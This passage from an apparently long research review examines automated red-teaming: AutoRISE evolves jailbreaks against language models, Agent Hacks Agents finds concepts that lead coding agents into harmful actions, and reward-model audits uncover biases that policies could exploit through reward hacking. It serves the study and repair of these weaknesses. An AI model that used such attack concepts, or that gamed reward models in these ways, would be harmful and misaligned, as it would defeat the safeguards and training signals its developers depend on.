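Diversity measures how much the prompts in a cycle differ from one another, and novelty is the share of prompts that differ enough from those in the previous three cycles. The coverage terms reward success across many types of harm and many target models. An edit that raises the success rate from 50% to 55% adds 0.03 to the score, but a fall of 30 percentage points in novelty cancels that gain. As in Karpathy's project, the agent keeps an edit only if it improves on the previous score.

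The harness also returns success rates for each technique and target, each judge's verdict, and sample responses. The agent uses these diagnostics to form a hypothesis about why the last version did well or badly, then makes an edit to test it. It records the hypothesis and the outcome in a scratchpad for later use. These explanations guide the agent's edits, but AutoRISE chooses which edits to keep based only on the score. It keeps an edit that raises the score even if the improvement came from something the agent never considered.

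Letting the agent write code helped. Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the search for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1, the only target model in this comparison. In the later cycles, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program.

For the main test, they ran the full search twice, once against four moderately resistant models and once against two more resistant ones, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. They turned each run's successful attacks into a fixed set of 200 prompts and tried both sets on five held-out models. They compared these sets with eight existing ones, the strongest of which was JBDistill-Bench.

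| Held-out model | JBDistill-Bench | AutoRISE, standard set | AutoRISE, frontier set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

The main result is the standard set's average of 40.0% against 23.0%. Much of that lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to GPT-4.1, one of the models the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are 28.0% and 19.5%. The frontier set has a lower average but transfers more evenly. The original techniques had almost stopped working on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, so the agent had to invent new ones, which also worked on models from other companies.

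If a developer replays a few stored attack prompts after a repair and they fail, that is only weak evidence that the repair worked. When Gautam and colleagues reran their prompts, only about 29% of the individual prompts worked again on GPT-5.4 and about 43% on o4-mini, because the models' responses vary randomly. Success rates over the whole set stayed stable. A prompt with a 29% chance of working on each attempt will fail three times in a row 36% of the time, even if nobody has changed the model.

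*RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes a search that keeps a readable document of attack advice and accepts a revision only if it improves attack success on separate validation cases. This filters out some revisions that seemed to help only by luck. The document can be easier to learn from than a list of prompts, but its purpose is still to guide the next attack.

### Agent Hacks Agents: explanations that can fail

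Agent Hacks Agents attacks two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run commands. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action. The paper tests each agent with three different models on three benchmarks, for 18 settings in all. The largest benchmark comes from *AgentHazard* (2026) and has 2,653 cases in which each step looks legitimate but the steps together cause harm.

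The loop looks for "vulnerability concepts", each made up of a claim about why an attack works, the condition that makes it possible, and an observation that would refute the claim. For example, one concept claims that an agent accepts a statement of ownership without proof. The attack is possible when nothing independently checks authorisation before a privileged action, and the claim is refuted if the agent verifies ownership.

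At each iteration, one sub-agent writes the hypothesis, including the failure it predicts and the observation that would refute it. A second sub-agent designs an attack to test the hypothesis. After the attack runs, a third compares the record of the target's actions with the prediction. If the attack succeeded in a way the hypothesis didn't predict, the result doesn't count as confirmation.

The order matters because an agent that has already seen an attack succeed can easily invent a plausible but false reason for it. If the agent commits to a prediction first, the result can show that its explanation is wrong. But if it predicts only that the target will follow the instruction, the result can't distinguish between possible reasons.

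A concept needs at least three confirmations before the loop promotes it to the set used in the final test. At least one must come from an attack that actually succeeded, and the concept's smoothed confirmation rate must be at least 0.6:

rate = (confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + refutations + 2)

With three confirmations and one refutation, the rate is 4/6, or 0.67, and the loop promotes the concept. A second refutation would lower the rate to 4/7, or 0.57, and the loop would not yet promote it. Another confirmation would then raise the rate to 5/8, or 0.625, which is enough for promotion. The minimum of three confirmations is necessary because a single confirmation already gives a rate of 2/3.

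This is still a modest standard of evidence, because the loop chooses its own test cases and the sub-agent that decides whether a prediction came true runs on the same model that made the prediction. Across the 18 settings, the loop promoted 117 concepts, with 574 confirmations and 85 refutations in total. It also recorded 269 failed ideas so that later iterations wouldn't repeat them.

Every ten iterations, a critic that takes no part in designing attacks reviews the loop with a fresh context. It checks whether the loop is combining concepts, neglecting some types of harm, or drifting towards hypotheses too vague to refute. It also looks for reward hacking, such as reusing one template with a few words changed or exploiting the way the judge reads a case. The critic then makes one recommendation for the next ten iterations.

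### What the checks contribute

For the final test, the developers froze the promoted concepts. A model chose one concept for each held-out case and wrote a single attack from it, with no retries. Averaged over the 18 settings, 47.0% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the strongest of five earlier search methods. Agent Hacks Agents also used fewer test attacks during discovery than any of those five methods.

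Part of the gap comes from the models used to search for attacks. Agent Hacks Agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while four of the five earlier methods used Qwen-3.7-Max. When the developers reran Agent Hacks Agents with Qwen against DeepSeek, it tied with the best of those four on the AgentHazard benchmark and beat the best of them by one case out of 98 on DTap. It kept a clear lead only on AgentDyn, with 19 successes out of 56 against 13. The fifth method, an adapted version of AutoRISE, used the same models as Agent Hacks Agents and still had lower average success on every benchmark. But it ran for at most 20 cycles, while Gautam and colleagues used 150 against their most resistant targets.

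The attacks published with the three benchmarks succeeded about 37% of the time on average, more often than any of the earlier search methods. Agent Hacks Agents succeeded about ten percentage points more often than the published attacks overall, but slightly less often on DTap.

The developers also removed parts of the loop one at a time:

| Version of the loop | Average held-out success |
|---|---|
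| Complete | 47.0% |
| Promotes a concept after one success | 43.0% |
| No critic | 41.2% |
| No check that the attack worked for the stated reason | 33.6% |

Checking the reason made the biggest difference. Without that check, the loop did about as well as the strongest earlier method. This is good evidence that tested explanations are more reusable than untested ones. The evidence for writing the hypothesis first is less direct, because none of these versions changed only the order of the steps.

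The critic's effect was easy to miss during the search. In the setting that paired AgentHazard with Claude Code and MiniMax M2.7, removing the critic barely changed success during discovery, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but lowered held-out success from 75.56% to 57.78%. Without the critic, the loop still found attacks that worked on the cases used in the search, but fewer of its concepts worked on new ones. This 17.78-point fall in held-out success was the largest in any of the 18 settings. The average fall was about 5.8 points, and three settings did slightly better without the critic.

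### From an explanation to a repair

With only a stored attack, a developer can block that example but won't know whether a differently worded attack would still work. An explanation of what made the attack possible also shows the developer what to change. For example, if an agent accepts claims of ownership because nothing checks them, the developer can add a check.

Agent Hacks Agents tried this on AgentHazard, grouping the concepts into families and writing a patch for each of the seven that occurred there. One patch requires authorisation from the system's operator before a privileged action. Another compares the combined effect of an agent's actions with what the task permits, which addresses harm split across several steps. Such attacks made up 253 of the 540 held-out attacks. With all the patches in place, the average success rate of the held-out attacks fell from 76.11% to 35.00%.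 Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety filter, reduced it to 49.4%, but did better than the patches in two of the six combinations of agent and model.

The experiment supports the explanations as well as the patches. Each attack ran from the same starting state with and without the patch for its family, so the drop in success suggests that the enabling condition mattered. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies similar reasoning to ordinary agent failures by replacing a suspected step and rerunning everything after it. If the outcome changes from failure to success, the step was at least partly responsible. The method produced a tested repair for 42.7% of failed runs.

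The 41.11-point fall is weaker evidence that the patched agents are secure. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and nobody ran a new search against the patched agents. The patches also relied on policies supplied by the operator, which the general filter didn't have. Of the 28 attacks that presented the task as fiction, 18 still succeeded after the patch meant to stop them. The reported results cover only attack success, so they don't show how often the patches block legitimate work.

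An explanation is also easier to reuse when a system changes. On AgentHazard, concepts discovered on one model had, on average, 88% of the success rate of concepts discovered on the target model itself. They transferred less reliably between benchmarks, and concepts from DTap succeeded only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn. Unlike a stored prompt that stops working, a concept that fails to transfer still gives the developer an enabling condition to look for in the new system. If that condition exists, a new attack based on the same concept is worth trying.

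For a reward model, the equivalent of a stored attack is a pair of responses ranked in the wrong order. Adding that pair to the training data may correct little beyond that one ranking. An explanation might identify a bias, such as preferring confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, and the kinds of question on which it occurs. Developers usually can't fix a learned reward model by adding a single check, but they could use the explanation to write new pairs that vary confidence and correctness separately, and retrain on some of them. They would still have to test whether retraining had removed the bias, using the pairs they kept out of training.

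## Searching for reward model biases with a language model

Pairs of responses that differ in one property can also reveal new biases, provided someone thinks of the right property to vary. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to come up with these properties. The model proposes possible biases in plain language, a fixed procedure tests them, and the model then writes new versions of the most promising ones. The search, which was run only on the Skywork-V2 family of reward models, found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight model, often prefers answers with invented details, and on some topics prefers text with three spaces between words.

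### Two measurements for each proposal

Wang and colleagues count a property, or attribute, as a bias if the reward model favours it and a more trustworthy judge doesn't. They measure both preferences on pairs of responses that differ only in the attribute A:

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A

A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a proxy for the gold reward.

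A language model constructs each pair by rewriting an ordinary response. It is told to add the attribute and leave everything else unchanged, including any mistakes. The original serves as the version without the attribute. Comparing ordinary responses that happen to have the attribute with ones that lack it would require a huge sample if the attribute is rare, and the two groups would also differ in other ways.

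### How candidates survive

Wang and colleagues wrote a list of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, conspiracy theories and workplace emails, and generated user prompts for each. Six language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

Wang and colleagues reverse the reward model's scores before showing them to the proposing model. The proposing model then reads several answers to the same prompt and lists features that separate the answers that appear to score lowest from the rest. Because the reward model actually scored those answers highest, the proposing model is looking for faults in the responses that training would encourage.

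The first round tests 64 candidates on 16 prompts. The procedure discards up to 40% of them with the lowest R(A), then up to 30% with the highest J(A). It keeps the 16 remaining candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. The language model is given the earlier results and writes four variations of each survivor. The next round tests both the survivors and their variations on a new sample of 32 prompts. After five rounds, at most ten candidates remain for each topic.

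Only 17 candidates, from seven of the 20 topics, also passed a validation step. These went to a final test on held-out prompts, with GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as rewriters. Ten were confirmed as biases.

### The triple-space bias

The search found the preference for triple spaces using prompts that asked for the assistant's opinion on politics. The proposing model probably didn't notice the pattern in the sampled answers, since a check found no triple spaces in them. This candidate came later, derived from earlier ones.

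In one pair, the original answer argues that a senator accused of misconduct should step aside until the case is resolved, and the rewrite has the same words with wider gaps. The reward model scored such rewrites higher by 1.27, 1.20 or 1.00 on average, depending on the rewriter. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of that size means roughly a 76% chance of preferring the badly spaced version, while the judge preferred it in 2% of pairs.

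To confirm a bias, Wang and colleagues took the middle of the three rewriters' p-values, doubled it, and multiplied by 17 to correct for the number of candidates. The result had to be below 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge. A large effect with only one rewriter can't pass, because the middle p-value is small only if at least two of the three are. The triple-space bias passed easily.

They then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics. The effect was +2.37 for conspiracy theories and +2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness, but −2.20 for Python debugging and −3.68 for workplace emails. It was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven. The simple average is only about +0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would have missed these effects.

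A policy could in principle learn to space its words widely on some topics and not others, but it is doubtful that it would, because the starting model almost never writes this way. Wang and colleagues concede that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

### When a rewrite changes two things

The method depends on the rewriter changing one attribute at a time. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, but technical vocabulary has no effect on its scores. If a rewriter asked to add technical vocabulary also makes the answer longer, the score will rise and the test will falsely indicate a bias towards technical vocabulary. A developer who retrained the reward model to correct that supposed bias would leave the bias towards length in place.

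Five of the 17 candidates show what the three rewriters can and can't catch:

| Attribute (topic) | Change in reward, by rewriter | Judge prefers it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words (politics) | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from an official (made-up events) | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes |
| Terms explained in brackets (AI consciousness) | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 36%, 39%, 26% | Yes |
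| Ends with "Hope this helps!" (Python) | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
| Long bullet points (TikTok ideas) | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |

The long bullet points have an average effect of 2.54, more than twice that of the triple spaces, but nearly all of it comes from one rewriter. That rewriter probably changed something else, such as the amount of content. The candidate failed the confirmation test. Two other candidates, a claim to have searched for information and the use of terms from cognitive psychology, failed for the same reason.

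Agreement between rewriters doesn't help if they all make the same unwanted change, which may have happened with the quotation bias. In one published pair, a user asks whether a game update secretly let console and PC players play together. In the original answer, the assistant says it can't verify this. The rewrite adds an invented quotation from the game's maker denying any such change. Because the quotation also answers the question, the reward model might be rewarding the answer rather than the quotation.

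Wang and colleagues suspected a wider preference for made-up material. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a broader attribute by hand: adding plausible but false details about a fictitious event. This time, the rewriter also had to preserve whether the response complied with the request or refused it. The reward still rose by 2.52, and the judge preferred the rewrite in only 15.6% of pairs. This result is stronger evidence than the original finding and concerns a more harmful bias. Wang and colleagues speculate that such a preference is one reason RLHF makes language models more convincing.

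A similar control would help in testing other confirmed biases. In several published pairs, the original is a one-sentence refusal and the rewrite adds a sentence, such as a suggestion to see a mental health professional. The reward model may favour almost any addition to a bare refusal. Adding a neutral sentence to the same refusals would show how much of the effect comes from the attribute.

The search looks for attributes that the reward model scores highly and the judge usually rejects, so it will also collect cases in which the judge is wrong. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't remove these cases, because the same judge compares the responses. Hardly anyone would defend triple spaces, but whether brief explanations in brackets improve an answer is partly a matter of taste, and the judge still chose them in about a third of pairs.

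The definition also excludes "Hope this helps!", because the judge has no preference for or against it, but the phrase still matters in training. A policy can easily add it to any answer, much as a policy in an earlier case learned to apologise constantly, and the phrase's reward lead of about 0.9 is enough to rank a worse answer above a slightly better one.

### Iteration and recall

To see whether the rounds of variation helped, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each proposed 320 candidates per topic. One ran for five rounds with four variations per survivor, and another ran for three rounds with eight per survivor. The third was a best-of-N search, which generated all 320 at once and kept the best.

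They scored each search by the strength of the biases it found, with a discount for repetition. The strongest bias counts in full, and each later one counts for its strength multiplied by one minus its similarity to the closest bias already counted. If a search finds biases of strength 2.0 and 1.5 whose descriptions have a similarity of 0.8, its score is 2.0 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 2.3.

The five-round search did best overall and the flat search did worst, as we would expect if feedback helps. But each search ran only once, and only six of the 20 topics produced any biases to compare. Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

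Finding biases doesn't reveal how many the search missed. To estimate this, the researchers planted three biases, which favored openings such as "Sure", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. A simple program could detect each attribute, so they could raise the reward model's score for every response that had it, lower the score in the copy of the reward model that served as the judge, and add random noise to both. The proposing model often named the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bias. It did best when the attribute was neither rare nor present in almost every response.

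From this, Wang and colleagues infer that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. The evidence is weak. Each success rate rests on ten trials, and the experiment tested only the first step, not the full search. All three planted biases are also well-known weaknesses of reward models, so a language model might guess them without using the scores. If it were guessing, we would expect it to succeed even under heavy noise. A strange bias that depends on the topic, like the one for triple spaces, would be a harder test of recall.

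### RewardExplainer: learning from the tests

Wang and colleagues use each test to accept or reject a candidate. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the results to train the model that proposes candidates.

The explainer, a language model with 4 to 12 billion parameters, reads two responses that the target reward model has ranked and proposes mechanisms, which are specific behaviours that might explain the ranking. To test each mechanism, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The explainer is then trained further, with the mechanisms that pass both tests as preferred examples and the rest as rejected ones. After training, it proposes mechanisms for new pairs without running any tests.

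He and colleagues tried this on three reward models. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, 48.4% of the best explainer's mechanisms passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o, which had supplied the explainer's initial training examples. The best results for the other two reward models were 41.4% and 45.3%. More than half of the mechanisms failed in each case, even though a score change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the mechanisms would pass both tests.

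A mechanism can pass in both directions even when much of its measured effect comes from another change. For the question "Why are waves always on land?", one mechanism was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. The lower-scoring response ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, and the rewriter replaced it with the invitation. The score rose by 2.47. When the rewriter removed the invitation from the higher-scoring response, the score fell by only 0.31. Most of the rise probably came from deleting the irrelevant question, but the mechanism passed because both changes had the right sign. Comparing the sizes of the two effects would have raised suspicion.

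To find biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 response pairs for each reward model. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference on that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the results. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context back to them
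- broadening the scope beyond the question
- more decisive wording than the content warrants
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer seem more credible

The human labels provide a check that doesn't depend on an LLM judge, but people judged whole responses. They may have rejected a response for a factual error even though whatever raised its score was harmless. Fifty pairs is also a small sample for establishing a general tendency.

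He and colleagues used these biases to build new training data. For each bias, they took 500 pairs of responses with human preferences and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include the bias, leaving the preferred response unchanged. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o, in a separate check, found the bias only in the rejected response and still judged the preferred response better. This left 528 to 811 pairs per reward model. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and retrained the reward models on the mixture.

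In every targeted pair, the response with the bias is the worse one. A reward model could therefore learn to penalise the behaviour even in good answers, as some newer models have come to penalise length. The ordinary pairs work against this, but He and colleagues don't report a test on good answers that are polished or state their uncertainty precisely.

### RewardHackBench as a fixed test

He and colleagues evaluated the retrained models on benchmarks including RewardHackBench, a fixed set of 1,203 response pairs. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced this benchmark alongside a method for repairing reward models without retraining. Each pair has a good response and a "hacked" one, which contains one of 13 known failure patterns. The patterns fall into five groups: false signs of authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a different question,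 and good style that hides errors.

The 784 professional pairs cover law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good responses, GPT-5-mini wrote the hacked versions, and three law students reviewed every pair. The hacked responses are only 1% longer on average than the good ones, so a preference for length can't explain the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general-purpose benchmark.

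Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models on 967 held-out pairs, scoring each model by how often it preferred the good response. Guessing would score 50%, and the models' averages ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. A 20-billion-parameter model had a lower average than two much smaller ones. Every model scored below 70% on at least one pattern, and some failures were severe. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B averaged 74.2% but chose correctly only 21.4% of the time when the hacked response omitted necessary caveats.

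After retraining by He and colleagues, all three of their reward models did better on this test. Much of the improvement, however, also appeared in a control group that they retrained on the same amount of ordinary preference data:

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
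| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data accounts for 60 to 70% of each gain. On Skywork, the targeted pairs add 0.4 points, or about four pairs out of 967. The evidence for them is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, a separate test of judging biases, where FsfairX's score rose from 62.6% to 65.1% with ordinary data and to 70.4% with targeted pairs. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, changed by less than two points in either direction. He and colleagues didn't train a policy against the retrained models, so it is unknown whether over-optimisation would begin later.

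The control comparison was possible because RewardHackBench uses the same questions for every model. An open-ended search finds different biases in each model and on each run, so its results from before and after a repair are hard to compare. A second search may find fewer biases only by chance.

But a fixed test measures only the failures its designers included. RewardHackBench has no pattern for odd spacing, and its hacked responses preserve the structure of the good ones, so a reward model could score 100% and still prefer triple spaces. Its designers also wrote the hacked responses without searching for what any particular reward model overrates. Nasr and colleagues criticised testing defences against known attacks like these. An open-ended search adapts to the reward model it targets and can find the particular topics where a bias appears.

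### How close this comes to autoresearch

The search by Wang and colleagues has much of the structure of an autoresearch loop, but the language model writes only descriptions of attributes. Wang and colleagues decided how to build the pairs, how many prompts to use and which candidates to keep, and the model can't change these choices. In Claudini, by contrast, the agents rewrote the search algorithm.

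This restriction leaves the model few ways to game the score, since it can write only a sentence, but it also prevents the model from fixing a flawed test. When a rewriter changes two things at once, an agent that could change the procedure could inspect the pairs, notice the second change and design a control for it, as Wang and colleagues did by hand for the invented details. For triple spaces, it could replace the rewriter with a line of code that widens the gaps and changes nothing else. It could also concentrate on topics where a bias looks strong. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the auditing model more freedom to act as an agent.

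The proposals also contain less information than the concepts in Agent Hacks Agents, because an attribute describes what the reward model prefers but not why. The description of the triple-space bias, for example, would not lead anyone to expect the bias to reverse on workplace emails.

More freedom would make the search more expensive, mainly because of the judging. Calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main cost of the experiments, which is why Wang and colleagues tested only one family of reward models. They expect falling prices to ease this, but an agent that ran hundreds of experiments would need many more judgements.

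## Adv-RM, REFORM and ARES: retraining on discovered failures

He and colleagues retrained reward models on the biases they had found, but they never trained a policy against the retrained models. Three other projects searched for failures in a reward model, retrained the model on them, and then trained policies on its scores. Adv-RM, published by Bukharin and colleagues in April 2025, has the most informative experiments. REFORM and ARES, both from 2026, search in ways that avoid some of Adv-RM's limits.

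The idea behind all three methods appeared earlier in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed adversarial reward functions, which would use adversarial training to find cases where the reward function and human annotators disagree. They didn't put this into practice, and Bukharin and colleagues argue that relying on annotators this way would be expensive and difficult. Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead. If the two models score a response very differently, at least one must be wrong, and the response is probably unlike anything in their training data.

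### Building the attack reward

Adv-RM trains an adversarial policy to write responses that fool a target reward model, R₁, but not a second model, R₂. The policy starts as an ordinary language model, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase a reward that combines the two models' scores. To make the scores comparable, Bukharin and colleagues rescale each model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

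The simplest attack reward would be the size of the disagreement, |R₁ − R₂|, given only when R₁ is above a threshold T(x). The threshold is the target's average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt, so the policy has to write something that the target scores higher than usual.

In this version, the disagreement can be large even when both reward models rate a response highly. The second version therefore replaces the disagreement with R₁ − λR₂, where λ is greater than 1, so a low score from the second model matters more than a very high score from the target. Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

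Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for responses that miss the threshold. The final formula is

R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

The constant C is a penalty large enough to make missing the threshold worse than clearing it. Its size in the experiments was 25, though the appendix lists it as −25, which fits the formula only if the constant is added. Below the threshold, the reward still rises with R₁, so the policy can learn to approach the threshold before ever crossing it.

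The following example uses invented scores, with λ = 10, T = 0.2 and C = 25:

| Invented response | R₁ | R₂ | Disagreement | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −7.0 |
| Very good answer that the target overrates | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −10.0 |
| Nonsense that fools only the target | 0.9 | −2.5 | 3.4 | 25.9 |
| Nonsense that fools neither model | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | −26.0 |

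The very good answer has the largest disagreement, so the simplest version of the reward would rank it above the nonsense that fools the target. The heavier weight on R₂ reverses that order. Without the threshold, the nonsense in the last row, which fools neither model, would earn −1.0 + 30.0 = 29.0, the highest reward in the table, and the policy could succeed by writing text that both models reject.

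Bukharin and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, and the results matched the example. The complete method succeeded on 93% of training prompts under their stricter criterion. It succeeded on 16% with equal weights on the two models, and on none without the threshold.

### From attacks to preference pairs

Adv-RM collects the responses that the adversarial policy writes throughout its training and keeps each one that clears the threshold and whose R₁ − λR₂ has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is how many standard deviations a value is above the average for the starting model's responses. Suppose that average is 0 and the standard deviation is 9, again invented numbers. The nonsense that fools the target then has a z-score of 25.9/9, or about 2.9, and passes. The good answer has a z-score of about −0.8 and fails. If the values follow a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of the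 starting model's responses would have a z-score above 1.96.

Each surviving adversarial response becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response comes from the starting model and is one that the target scores above its average for that prompt. The target still scores the adversarial response higher, so every new pair contradicts its current ranking.

No person labels these pairs. Bukharin and colleagues rely on the filter to select responses that are actually worse, and when it selects one that isn't, the new label is wrong. They accept this risk because the attack usually succeeds.

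Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then trained a new adversarial policy against that model, added the failures it found, and retrained again. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. Adding more adversarial data made the final policies worse. They suspect that the adversarial responses are too similar to one another, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits.

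Adv-RM's two rounds took 672 GPU-hours on A100 processors, three times the 224 needed to train one reward model and one policy conventionally. Most of the extra GPU-hours went to training the adversarial policies, each of which takes about as long to train as an ordinary policy.

### How often the attack succeeded

The synthetic experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Bukharin and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its labels, changing only the random seed that set the data order. They used one as the target and the other as the second model.

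They applied both the standard criterion and their own stricter one. The standard criterion requires the target and the gold reward to rank a pair in opposite orders. The stricter one requires the target to score the attack above its average for the starting model's responses, and the gold reward to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average for those responses.

On 128 test prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time:

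| Method | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| TextFooler (replaces words with synonyms) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Over-optimised policy | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| StyleAdv (rewrites the response in another style) | 0% | 0% |
| RRM (uses a response to a different prompt) | 0% | 0% |

The baselines are weak. TextFooler and StyleAdv come from research on fooling text classifiers, and they change a response too slightly to make the target and the gold reward disagree. RRM is a method of adding training data, which Bukharin and colleagues repurposed as an attack. However, Adv-RM generated only four attacks per prompt and kept the one with the highest R₁ − λR₂, while TextFooler and StyleAdv generated at least 50.

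The over-optimised policy is the most informative baseline, because it shows what ordinary training leads to. Bukharin and colleagues trained it for three times the number of steps that gave the best result, and it mostly wrote good responses with minor faults, such as excessive formatting. Adv-RM's failures are much more severe, so it isn't obvious that an ordinary policy would ever reach them or that fixing them would help in training.

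The attack also worked on three reward models that were then among the best on the RewardBench benchmark. Bukharin and colleagues used another strong reward model as the second model. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged 128.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Best baseline, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
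|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 76% | 82% |

The human results roughly support the paper's headline success rate of over 80%. The 79% has a standard error of almost six points. Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses without punctuation.

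The human judges and Llama 405B disagreed widely about the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues point out that adversarial responses can fool an LLM judge too. Llama 405B and the target model are both Llama models, which may be why they made similar mistakes. A search that used Llama 405B as its gold reward would have discarded most of the attacks that people recognised as successful.

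### What disagreement reveals about quality

Adv-RM depends on disagreement between two reward models being a sign of poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in the synthetic setting by measuring the correlation between disagreement and the gold score. On ordinary responses from the starting model, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On responses from the adversarial policy, it was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in gold scores (0.70² = 0.49).

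The contrast helps explain the mixed record of reward model ensembles, an older defence that uses several reward models during policy training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes these methods as optimising the policy conservatively, for example against the lowest score in the ensemble or with a penalty for disagreement between the models. They reduce reward hacking in the set-up of Gao and colleagues, but developers must train and run several reward models. Bukharin and colleagues add that ensembles slow reward hacking without preventing it. If disagreement is unrelated to quality on ordinary responses, penalising it mostly adds noise while the policy is still writing such responses.

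Adv-RM uses disagreement between two reward models only where it is large. It needs the second model only during the search, so the final policy trains on a single model's scores.

The correlation of −0.70 is less reassuring than it looks, because the adversarial policy had learned to write responses that the target accepts and the second model rejects. The correlation mainly shows that the second model was usually right to reject them. It can't show how many poor responses both models accept, because the search avoids those.

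### Training policies on the retrained reward model

A retrained reward model is useful only if policies can train on it longer before the gold reward falls. In the synthetic setting, policies trained on the Adv-RM reward model showed little reward hacking. Their best gold reward was only slightly higher than that of policies trained on a conventional reward model, and most of the difference appeared later in training, when the conventional policies' gold reward was falling.

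In real training, developers can't see the gold reward and can easily train past its peak, so a slower decline is valuable even if the peak hardly moves. A developer who could see the gold reward would gain little from the slower decline, because they would stop at the peak.

For a more realistic test, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and evaluated the policies with two LLM judges and a larger reward model. With Adv-RM, the policy kept improving over the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. The paper's introduction gives the upper figure, three times as many steps without reward hacking.

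This result partly answers the doubt about severity. Ordinary training rarely produces failures as bad as Adv-RM's, but retraining on those failures still delayed the decline. Perhaps a reward model trained to give extreme cases low scores also gives lower scores to milder versions of them, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

RRM trains a reward model without any search, by adding comparisons between a response to the prompt and random responses to other prompts. Bukharin and colleagues found it to be a strong baseline, although training with Adv-RM was much more stable. So a reward model gains something just from learning to reject irrelevant text, and examples found by search help further. RRM and Adv-RM could also be combined.

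The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, where the conventional reward model scored 83.3% and the Adv-RM model 84.0%. A developer choosing by benchmark accuracy would have seen almost no reason to prefer the Adv-RM model.

Bukharin and colleagues retrained only reward models with 8 billion parameters. They attacked much larger ones but report no attempt to harden them, so it is unclear whether 1,000 pairs would be enough for a reward model with 340 billion parameters and a different training history.

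### Errors that both reward models share

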